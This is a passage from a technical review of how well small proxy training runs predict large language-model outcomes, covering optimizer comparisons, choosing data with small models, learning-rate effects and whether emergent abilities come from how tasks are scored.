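| 1 | 3.00 | 3.10 | A by 0.10 |
| 10 | 2.65 | 2.69 | A by 0.04 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 | Practically tied |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 2.20 | B by 0.03 |
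| 10,000 | 2.10 | 2.05 | B by 0.05 |

The curves cross where A's advantage in the second term, 0.20·C^(−0.15), equals its disadvantage of 0.10 in the first. This happens when C^(−0.15) = 0.5, so C = 2^(1/0.15), or about 102. Measured in compute, B's lead at C = 10,000 is larger than A's lead at C = 1, since A would need 3.3 times the compute to close the gap, compared with 1.6 times for B.

More seeds at C = 1 would only make the developer more certain of the wrong choice. A second pair of runs at C = 10 would show A's lead falling from 0.100 to 0.042, a clear warning, but not enough to determine whether B will overtake A. If the lead keeps falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in C, B overtakes A near C = 50. If it keeps falling by the same proportion, A is still ahead by 0.017 at C = 100 and stays ahead at every larger scale. A third pair at C = 100 would show a tie, which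 rules out the proportional decline as long as the noise between seeds is well below 0.017. The two runs in that third pair together take 2 percent of the compute of the final run.

B wins in this example because its irreducible error is lower. Gundlach and colleagues regard the irreducible error as a property of the text. On that view, two recipes trained on the same text should share it, and their curves can cross only if something else differs, such as the exponents. A developer who fits a separate irreducible error to each recipe may therefore find a crossing that isn't real. The forecast that post-norm would eventually overtake pre-norm depended on fitting the irreducible errors separately.

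### Ten years of progress in small models

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find these gains by ablation. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

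Most components made little difference. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) gave a gain of 1.17×, a newer way of encoding token order 1.44×, AdamW instead of the simplest optimizer 1.67×, and better placement of the normalization layers 1.87×. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 percent.

Gundlach and colleagues also compared the complete modern transformer with an *LSTM*, the dominant kind of language model before the transformer. All the changes together gave a gain of 7.9×, well below the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the individual gains. Removing one component from a recipe designed around it can exaggerate what that component contributes. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. *OmniOpt* (2026), a benchmark of optimizers, found a related problem with two refinements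 to Muon. Both still helped when the model grew from 350 million to 1 billion parameters, but their benefits were no longer additive on a different architecture.

Gundlach and colleagues then used estimates from other papers for the improvements they could not test: about 2× for *mixture-of-experts* models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers. This brought the total to 76×, about 1/290 of Ho and colleagues' estimate.

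To look for the rest, they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted power laws relating the remaining loss to compute, with exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. A transformer with all its post-2017 components reverted had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those components seem to give a roughly constant gain across scales.

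Extended to the compute of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, these results give a total gain of 3,360×:

| Source of the gain | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better split between parameters and data | 3.7× |
| All other changes counted | 2.6× |

The first two improvements depend on scale. They make up 88 percent of the total gain, measured logarithmically because the gains multiply. At 10^16 operations, the total gain would be only about 20×. A laboratory that tested the transformer only on very small models would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value.

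The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large scales is not conclusive, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as such. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, so the estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curves to tens of thousands of times more compute. If the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10^16 operations, the total becomes 485× or 35,860×. The transformer exponent agrees with an earlier study, but they found little research on scaling LSTMs to check the LSTM exponent against, and they concede that better tuning might improve the LSTM. They also chose learning rates from much shorter trial runs, although the best rate tends to fall as runs get longer.

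The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers already widens within the tested range. The 22,000× figure is also uncertain. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill has argued that it may be about ten times too high, because the models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute.

When an improvement's size depends on scale, measured progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train the same mixture-of-experts recipe with more compute every year, its gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×.

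### Optimizers and weak baselines

AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use, adjusts the step for each parameter separately. Newer *matrix-based* optimizers, such as Muon, Soap and Kron, treat the parameters of a layer as a matrix and adjust them jointly. Many papers claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, but few developers adopted them.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that the baselines were poorly tuned. Several of the papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made a model with about 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double the speed of training without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Giving both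 optimizers the same settings does not make the comparison fair either, because the best settings can differ between optimizers. Lion, a close relative of AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

The team then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers. For models of 130 million, 300 million and 520 million parameters, they varied one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and continued until no change helped. They ran this search, or a shorter version of it, with four amounts of training data, from about 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. The speedup is the number of tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's final loss, divided by the number that optimizer used.

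No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times faster than the tuned AdamW. The matrix-based ones came closest to that figure at 130 million parameters, fell to roughly 1.3 times at the next two sizes, and reached only about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon's lower loss no longer improved benchmark results. With the most training data, AdamW averaged 67.15 percent and Muon 66.98. A scaling law the team fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

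A full search at 1.2 billion parameters took too much compute to repeat for every optimizer, so the team predicted the settings from the smaller models. They checked the predicted settings for AdamW, and a full search lowered the loss by no more than 0.003. This suggests the baseline was well tuned, but it doesn't show whether Muon's predicted settings were equally good.

### Does the advantage really shrink?

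Qiu and colleagues think the decline comes from how researchers choose settings for the larger models. They used the same widths and depths as Wen and colleagues, tuned each optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, and scaled the settings for larger models with μP and a rule that divides weight decay by the width. Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay fixed as the models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW on the largest model.

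Qiu and colleagues also doubled and halved the learning rate and weight decay of the larger models, and none of these changes improved any optimizer's results. Their experiments show that bad scaling rules can make a constant gain look like a shrinking one. They don't establish that bad scaling rules caused the decline Wen and colleagues saw, since Wen and colleagues searched for settings directly up to 520 million parameters and saw some decline even there. The two teams also used different data and batch sizes. The difference in batch size doesn't explain the disagreement, because Qiu and colleagues expect matrix-based optimizers to do better with larger batches, and Wen and colleagues used larger batches but found a smaller gain.

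*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026), a tiny study, shows how easily tuning can distort a trend. Xin tested a version of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the new one led by 0.035 bits per byte of text in the smallest model, equivalent to a gain of 1.52×. After Xin tuned each version separately, the lead was 0.0026 bits per byte and the gain was 1.03×.

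The trend with size also depended on tuning. Between 1.9 million and 15 million active parameters (those the model uses for each token), the untuned lead fell from 0.035 to 0.024, while the tuned lead rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051. The shared setting was too strong for both versions, especially the old one, but it suited them better as the models grew. The untuned lead therefore mostly reflected how badly the setting fitted the old version. The fall in the untuned lead is far too large to be noise, but the growth of the tuned lead is tentative, because Xin used only one seed at the two larger sizes and some of the best settings lay outside the range tested.

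Both kinds of tuning error can make a new optimizer's advantage appear to shrink as models grow. Undertuning AdamW is likely to hurt it most in small models, where Lourie and colleagues found good settings to be rarest, so the new optimizer looks best there. In large models, settings copied from small ones without the right scaling rule can hurt the new optimizer more than AdamW. A real decline would produce much the same results, and the published runs do not yet distinguish the two. Kimi K2, a very large Chinese model, was trained with a variant of Muon, but without a matching AdamW run it cannot show whether the decline is real.

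### Reversals without a change in model size

The best optimizer can also depend on factors other than model size. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, Muon was the best matrix-based optimizer at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron did better at 160 or more. The ranking can also change during training, because the loss curves of different optimizers may cross several times as the learning rate falls. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs.

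Batch size can also reverse the ranking of optimizers. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that Soap did best with smaller batches and Shampoo with the largest, even after extensive retuning at each batch size. Large runs usually use larger batches, so a proxy run with small batches might lead researchers to choose the wrong optimizer even if model size had no effect on the ranking.

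Which optimizer wins may also depend on whether researchers compare them at equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that, in small models, Muon beat AdamW in every comparison at equal data. At equal training time, AdamW did better on language, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. Wen and colleagues cite work that brought this overhead below 10 percent. A developer who tests Muon in a small, unoptimized run may therefore reject it for overhead that the large run would mostly avoid.

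## Choosing training data with small models

Developers usually use small models to decide which web pages to discard, how strictly to remove duplicates, and how much code or mathematics to include. For a long time there was little evidence that this worked, because developers trained large models only on the datasets they had chosen. More recently, several groups have trained larger models on every candidate dataset and compared how the small and larger models rank them.

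### How often small models pick the better corpus

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *DataDecide*. They used 25 *corpora*, or collections of text. Some were well-known public collections, and others were variants of these, for example without the code or with only the pages that a quality filter ranked in the top 10 percent. For each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 100 tokens per parameter. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 1,050 models in total. The target ranking ordered the corpora by the largest models' average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

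*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of corpora in which the same corpus produces the better model at both the small and the target size. Twenty-five corpora make 300 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right. Comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right answer for about 80 percent of the pairs, or 240. Each small run takes about 2 percent of the compute of a target run, so a developer can test all 25 corpora with little more than half the compute of one target run. Decision accuracy rose fairly steadily with each tenfold increase in the compute of the small runs.

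The 60 wrong pairs may matter less than they seem to, because decision accuracy counts misranking a near tie the same as misranking two corpora that are far apart. The target ranking is also noisy. For some corpora, the 1-billion-parameter models' scores on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 2 points and three seeds per corpus, the difference between two corpora's average scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If two corpora are closer than that on a benchmark, even the large runs don't reliably show which is better.

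The amount of compute needed for useful rankings differed greatly between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target were enough. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were hardly better than guessing until the compute approached that of the target run. The most predictable benchmarks had little noise between seeds, large differences between corpora, or both.

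Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small model sizes and extrapolating each corpus's score to 1 billion parameters. None was more accurate than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. This is surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one corpus will overtake another at a larger size. The 80 percent success rate suggests that overtaking is fairly uncommon, but the measured trends often crossed, and the team had trouble telling real crossings from noise. Errors in the fitted curves probably cancelled out the benefit of using more sizes.

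### Measuring models that fail the test

Small models often do no better than guessing on a benchmark, so their scores can't be used to rank datasets, but their losses may still be informative. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared the losses of small and large models trained on ten datasets. Six of the datasets came from single sources, such as books or Wikipedia, and four came from automatic data-selection methods. The large models had 760 million parameters and the small ones had as few as 40 million.

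The team measured agreement by R², the share of the variation in the large models' losses explained by a linear fit to the small models' losses. With 57-million-parameter models, which took 175 times less compute than the large ones, R² was at least 0.97 on four of six test sets, but 0.89 on the Pile, a varied collection of text, and only 0.65 on SQuAD, a reading test. With 40-million-parameter models, which took about 370 times less compute, the relation was weak on both SQuAD and TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. How far compute could be reduced before the small models became unreliable therefore depended on the test.

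These high values are consistent with the 20 percent of wrong choices in Magnusson and colleagues' experiment. A model trained only on scientific papers and one trained only on books have very different losses on web text, so they are easy to rank correctly. Many of the corpora in that experiment are variants of one another, and developers usually have to choose between options as similar as these.

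Khaddaj and colleagues also found high correlations on two benchmarks where the small models' answers were no better than guesses. If better data raises the probability that a small model assigns to the right answer from 10 to 15 percent, while a wrong answer stays at 40 percent, the model's loss falls. Its score doesn't change because it still gets the question wrong.

Magnusson and colleagues ranked corpora by the probability that small models assigned to the right answer. On two programming benchmarks, this raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80 percent. On several others, including the general-knowledge test MMLU, decision accuracy exceeded 80 percent with 0.01 percent of the target model's compute. The method did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. On some benchmarks, its rankings stopped improving as the small models approached the target's size, and rankings by ordinary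 scores became more accurate.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each next token of a worked solution written by an expert, in this case a much larger language model. The model doesn't have to solve the problem itself. The paper combines ten statistics, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely ones, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 possible measures.

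They tested the measures on Magnusson and colleagues' models. The best one, top-five accuracy with more weight on common tokens, ranked the 25 corpora with a decision accuracy above 0.85, using models trained with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times more compute to reach the same accuracy. The measure also did better at nearly every compute budget than rBridge, an earlier method that needs the expert model's probabilities as well as its text.

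The figure of 0.85 is probably somewhat optimistic, because the team picked the best of 80 measures after seeing how well each one worked on these corpora. Another of their experiments, which ranked 18 finished reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks, suggests how much this can matter. The single measure they picked had an average correlation of 0.62 with the true rankings when they chose it using all the results, but 0.54 when they chose it using only other benchmarks and a subset of the models. Ordinary loss on web text had a correlation of only 0.36, so the approach is still useful. But the best measure for ranking those models was not the best one for choosing data, and nobody has yet tested the method on choosing data for difficult reasoning tasks.

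### Finding the proportions of a mixture

Deciding how much of each data source to use is harder than choosing among finished corpora. With 24 topics, there are too many possible mixtures to test, so developers train small models on a sample of them, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and use it to find the mixture likely to perform best. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI used this kind of method for its Olmo 3 models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

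*Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) tested how small the models could be. The team trained small models and 1-billion-parameter target models on the same mixtures of 24 web topics, then ranked the mixtures at each model size by average loss on the correct answers to 52 tasks. They compared the rankings using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation with the target models' ranking was at least 0.89 for models with 15 million parameters or more, but only 0.73 for models with 1 million. The team therefore advises against using 1-million-parameter models, which the earlier method RegMix had recommended.

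*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) reports better results with 1-million-parameter models. It fitted simple formulas to the results of 512 such models, and even the simplest formula predicted most of the ranking of new mixtures at 60 million and 1 billion parameters. The difference may arise because fitting a formula to 512 runs averages out much of the noise that affects comparisons between individual runs.

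The best mixture can shift with model size even when the ranking of tested mixtures stays stable. *Domain2Vec* (2025) combined two sources in steps of 20 percentage points and found almost the same ranking at 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, although the ranking differed a lot between test sets. In *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), larger models did best with more knowledge-rich text and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) used small runs to predict the best mixture for a 700-million-parameter model, and this mixture beat the one that was best at 200 million. These results are compatible because the optimum can move by several percentage points without changing the order of mixtures that are 20 points apart.

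### The trouble with identical settings

Most of these comparisons use the same learning rate and other hyperparameters for every dataset, so any difference between the models must come from the data or from chance. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a data team should instead look for the dataset that gives the best model after the hyperparameters are tuned for it. They say that at AI companies, a separate team does this tuning after the data team recommends a dataset.

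The two questions differ in where the tuning comes in:

identical settings: compare loss(A, λ₀) with loss(B, λ₀)

tuned settings: compare min over λ of loss(A, λ) with min over λ of loss(B, λ)

Here A and B are datasets, λ is any combination of settings, and λ₀ is the combination the data team happened to choose. An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Each dataset has its own best learning rate, and the loss rises as the rate moves away from it.

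| Learning rate | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.20 | 3.21 | A |
| 0.0006 | 3.21 | 3.18 | B |
| 0.0012 | 3.24 | 3.17 | B |

A team that tests datasets A and B at a learning rate of 0.0003 will choose A, although B reaches a lower loss at its own best learning rate. The comparison correctly measures the effect of the data at 0.0003, but the team would use a different rate to train the large model on B.

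Wang and colleagues found such reversals in real models. They trained models with 125 million parameters on either DCLM, a widely used web corpus, or a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. At one typical learning rate, DCLM gave lower loss and better benchmark scores, but at a slightly higher rate, also typical, the stricter version did better on both. They suggest that more repetitive text favors lower learning rates.

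Another test compared six mixtures of web pages that an automatic filter had rated better or worse. At a learning rate of 0.003, a mixture with 70 percent better-rated pages performed best. But after tuning, its loss was more than 0.05 higher than that of the mixture with 50 percent. These models had 1 billion parameters, so the problem affects larger models too.

The strength of the objection depends on how developers tune in practice. The training team can't tune the frontier run, only smaller ones. If it tunes those on the chosen dataset, Wang and colleagues are asking the right question. If it takes the learning rate from a standard formula based only on model size, the data team should compare datasets under that formula. Magnusson and colleagues did roughly this, so their 80 percent figure applies to developers who follow such a formula. It may not apply to those who tune for each dataset,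 because tuning could change how the datasets rank at the target size as well as at small sizes.

### A very small learning rate

Tuning every small model separately would take many more runs. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The resulting models perform poorly because they learn so slowly, but the team only needs their ranking.

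The reasoning starts from a single training step. To a good approximation, a step changes the loss on the validation text, which the model doesn't train on, by

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how much the direction that improves predictions on the training data also improves them on the validation text, and b measures the curvature of the loss in that direction. When η is very small, the second term is negligible, so the ranking depends on a. Wang and colleagues expect a to order datasets similarly in small and large models, because it mostly reflects how closely the training data resembles the validation text.

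But this formula doesn't explain why the ranking should also hold after tuning. By the same formula, the best step lowers the loss by a²/(2b), which depends on curvature too. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 12, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 8. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss slightly more, by 0.0094 against 0.0086. With the best step for each dataset, B lowers it more, by 0.051 against 0.042.

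Wang and colleagues partly fill this gap with a proof for random-feature models, simple networks in which only the last layer is trained. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough, it very probably ranks two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide one. The proof also requires enough training steps for the network to nearly reach its final state, but a language model trained at a tiny learning rate usually stops far short of that. The proof therefore makes the remedy plausible, but the main evidence for it is experimental.

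The team tested it on 23 datasets, which differed in their sources, filtering or deduplication. The small models had 70 million or 125 million parameters, and the target models had 774 million or 1 billion. For each dataset, the team tuned the target models over six learning rates, four batch sizes and three values of weight decay. The whole project took more than 20,000 training runs.

With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models' dataset rankings and those of the tuned 774-million-parameter model was below 0.75. With rates below 10⁻⁴, it rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model, and it exceeded 0.95 for one of them when the target was the 1-billion-parameter model. If a developer used ordinary rates and tried only the few top-ranked datasets at full scale, the best of these could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset overall. Tiny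 rates consistently reduced this gap.

Further tests support the explanation. When the team added up a over the first 2,000 steps, small and large models ranked the datasets almost identically by this total at low learning rates, with a correlation above 0.98. At higher rates, the total still had a correlation of about 0.88 with the tuned target ranking, while the correlation for the small models' actual loss fell below 0.4. So the signal about the data was still present at ordinary rates, but other effects of large steps hid it. Tiny rates also reduced the variation between seeds, and in one test they gave a correlation above 0.95 after about a quarter of the training steps.

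The remedy is likely to choose data poorly if the validation text is poorly chosen, because it may mainly measure how closely a dataset resembles that text. It may also undervalue material, such as advanced proofs, that helps only once a model has learned a great deal. Wang and colleagues' target models were too small to test this.

### When scarce data repeats

Keeping a mixture's proportions the same in the small run as in the large one can also mislead. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of excellent text and wants it to make up 10 percent of a run on 16 billion tokens. The model will train on that text 16 times. In a test run on 1 billion tokens, 10 percent is 100 million, so the model trains on the text only once. The small run therefore doesn't show the harm from heavy repetition, and a developer who relies on it will tend to use too much of the scarce text.

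In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) measured this error by mixing about 117 million tokens of selected Wikipedia articles with ordinary web pages. They kept the model's size fixed and shortened the training. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model, the best mixture in a run with a sixteenth of the tokens was 85 percentage points from the best mixture in the full run. When they also cut the Wikipedia text to a sixteenth, so that the model saw each article as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

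With a 30-million-parameter model, however, the correction raised the error from 25 to 55 points. Developers with enough compute for longer runs can also do without it. For the largest model, fitting a line through the best mixtures found at two training lengths, without the correction, gave an error of 9 points, but the two lengths together used 19 percent of the full run's tokens instead of about 6 percent.

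Wang and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem because their models train on each document only once. A frontier developer may have to repeat documents, especially with a strict filter. If a filter keeps 300 billion tokens of web text, a test run on 100 billion never repeats any of it, but a run on 15 trillion would have to go through it 50 times. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work which found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the benefit declines. A filter that performs best in every small comparison could therefore be too strict for the large run.

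### The size of the verified targets

Nearly all the target models in these checks had between 700 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Magnusson and colleagues' largest runs took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 1/700,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The rankings that used the least compute came from models with 4 million parameters and were checked against models with 1 billion, which took about 100,000 times more compute. Success over that range doesn't guarantee that rankings will hold from 1 billion parameters to frontier scale.

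The tests are limited in a similar way. Magnusson and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because models of up to 1 billion parameters can make some progress on them. Frontier developers care more about long programming tasks and difficult mathematics, where models of this size mostly fail. There isn't yet a target ranking for these abilities to compare small models with.

A few published results involve larger models, but they are weaker tests. *MergeMix* (2026) used a mixture chosen for an 8-billion-parameter model in a late stage of training a 16-billion-parameter model, where it did better than a hand-tuned mixture. The second model was only twice as large, and comparing two mixtures provides little evidence about a whole ranking. Olmo 3 reached 32 billion parameters, but Chen and colleagues checked the rankings only up to 1 billion.

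A frontier company could run a larger check by training a 10-billion-parameter model on each of the 25 corpora, with 100 tokens per parameter and three seeds. This would take about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 1 percent of the estimate for Grok 4. Each of these target runs would still be about 8,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. Companies may have done something like this privately.

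## Emergent behavior and other breaks between scales

Pretraining loss falls smoothly as models grow, so developers can forecast it from small runs. Some abilities don't seem to develop so smoothly. Small models fail at a task almost completely, while larger models of the same family succeed. Researchers call such abilities *emergent*, and a short argument concludes that proxy runs are useless for studying them:

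1. Some behavior appears only above a certain scale.
2. A proxy run below that scale does not show the behavior.
3. Therefore, no proxy run below that scale can provide any information about it.

König and colleagues argue that an emergent behavior, by definition, "cannot be studied with proxies below the threshold" at which it begins. If they are right, a developer who wants a model to solve difficult mathematical problems can't use small runs to predict whether it will, or to choose data that would help.

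### Abilities that seemed to arrive suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and collected dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-3 models and 68 billion for Google's LaMDA models. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

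Chance-level scores can mislead researchers about what a larger model will do. On Word in Context, a test of word meanings, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested training a different kind of model of about the same size. But Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without those changes.

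Some techniques also worked only in large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, beat ordinary prompting only once training compute reached around 10²³ operations. In one study, training models to follow written instructions hurt performance on new tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved it in a much larger model. A laboratory that tested either technique only on small models would have rejected it.

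These thresholds depend on the recipe as well as on scale. Soon after the study on instructions, another group got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design. Meta's LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute, because it was trained on more and better-filtered text. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

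### Apparent jumps from harsh scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, then

probability of a fully correct answer = p^10

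| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in real answers are not independent, but the scores they measured roughly followed this pattern.

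A short test exaggerates the jump in accuracy between scales. A model with 0.1 percent accuracy has about a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested both effects on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even the smallest model did better than chance when they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions.

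"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined published claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 percent of the claims relied on one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the expected text, and the other gives full credit for the correct option in a multiple-choice question and none otherwise. BIG-Bench has about 40 scoring rules, so if emergence came from the tasks themselves, it should appear under more of those rules. The researchers also produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

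Schaeffer and colleagues state that they have not shown that language models lack emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under an all-or-nothing score but improves smoothly under a finer one. For planning a run, the label matters less than whether the developer can use the smooth measure to predict the score that users care about.

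Converting per-token accuracy into accuracy on whole answers magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a developer uses small runs to forecast that the large model will get 95 percent of tokens right, give or take 2 percentage points. The share of ten-token answers that are fully correct could then be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. The developer would at least know that the large model can do the task, which they could not tell from the small models' scores of zero.

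*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also create an apparent threshold that disappears when researchers look at the groups separately. It recommends checking whether an emergent ability persists when the scoring rule, prompt and subset of questions change, and whether anyone can identify a new mechanism inside the larger model.

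### Thresholds that survive a gentler score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found thresholds that remained under smoother scoring. The team trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on twelve benchmarks. On eight of these, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two collections of exam questions and two language versions of a set of math word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually as it fell further.

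The team also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option on the exam questions, and found the same threshold. A third measure, the *Brier score*, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to all the options, so lower is better. It was already falling before the loss reached 2.2, which seemed at first to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

But the Brier score can fall without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25 percent gets 0.75, only because it is less confident, since it is no more likely to pick the right answer. Above a loss of 2.2, the models' scores were no better than 0.75, so the improvement in that range was not progress on the exams. A smooth measure is therefore useful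 for forecasting only if it measures the ability in question.

Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. Small runs that all lack the ability can still be used to forecast a larger run's loss, but not the loss at which the ability appears. In an invented example, the loss is 1.7 + C^(−0.1), where C is compute in units of the smallest run. Runs at C = 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 2.70, 2.49 and 2.33, and all score 25 percent on a four-option exam, as expected from guessing. A developer can forecast from these runs that the loss will reach 2.2 at about C = 1,000, but the exam scores don't show that the ability will emerge there. The developer has to know that from an earlier model trained on similar text.

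The 2.2 figure applies only to Du and colleagues' text and tokenizer, because both affect the loss. Part of the threshold on exams may also come from their multiple-choice format. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites work that found MMLU scores jump once a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions. The format can't explain the threshold on the word problems, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

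Some thresholds follow from the architecture. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only with a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring rule cannot remove this limit. So some behavior does appear only above a certain scale, but the most firmly established cases are artificial tasks, and many of the famous examples from 2022 resulted partly from how the tasks were scored.

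### Runs that differ only in their seed

The claim that a proxy run below the threshold doesn't show the behavior depends on all runs of a given size behaving alike. Researchers seldom check whether they do, because they usually train one model per size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds.

In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes, some models could add the longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few fell in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded and the average score of the successful ones both rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a sudden jump, but with different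 seeds might have seen steady improvement.

The two groups remained when the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so harsh scoring did not cause the split.

The experiment did find a real minimum size. One-layer models of any width added perfectly at the lengths in their training data but never managed longer additions. Successful runs first became more than isolated cases at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the team varied the width instead. Most runs succeeded only at well above these sizes, so there is a range of sizes in which most proxy runs fail at the task but a few succeed.

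Finding the few seeds that succeed takes many runs. If 5 percent of seeds succeed, a single run misses the ability 95 percent of the time, and three runs all miss it 86 percent of the time. A researcher needs 45 runs for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Averaging over a few seeds doesn't solve the problem either. If 30 percent of runs score 90 and the rest score 0, the average is 27, a score that no run gets.

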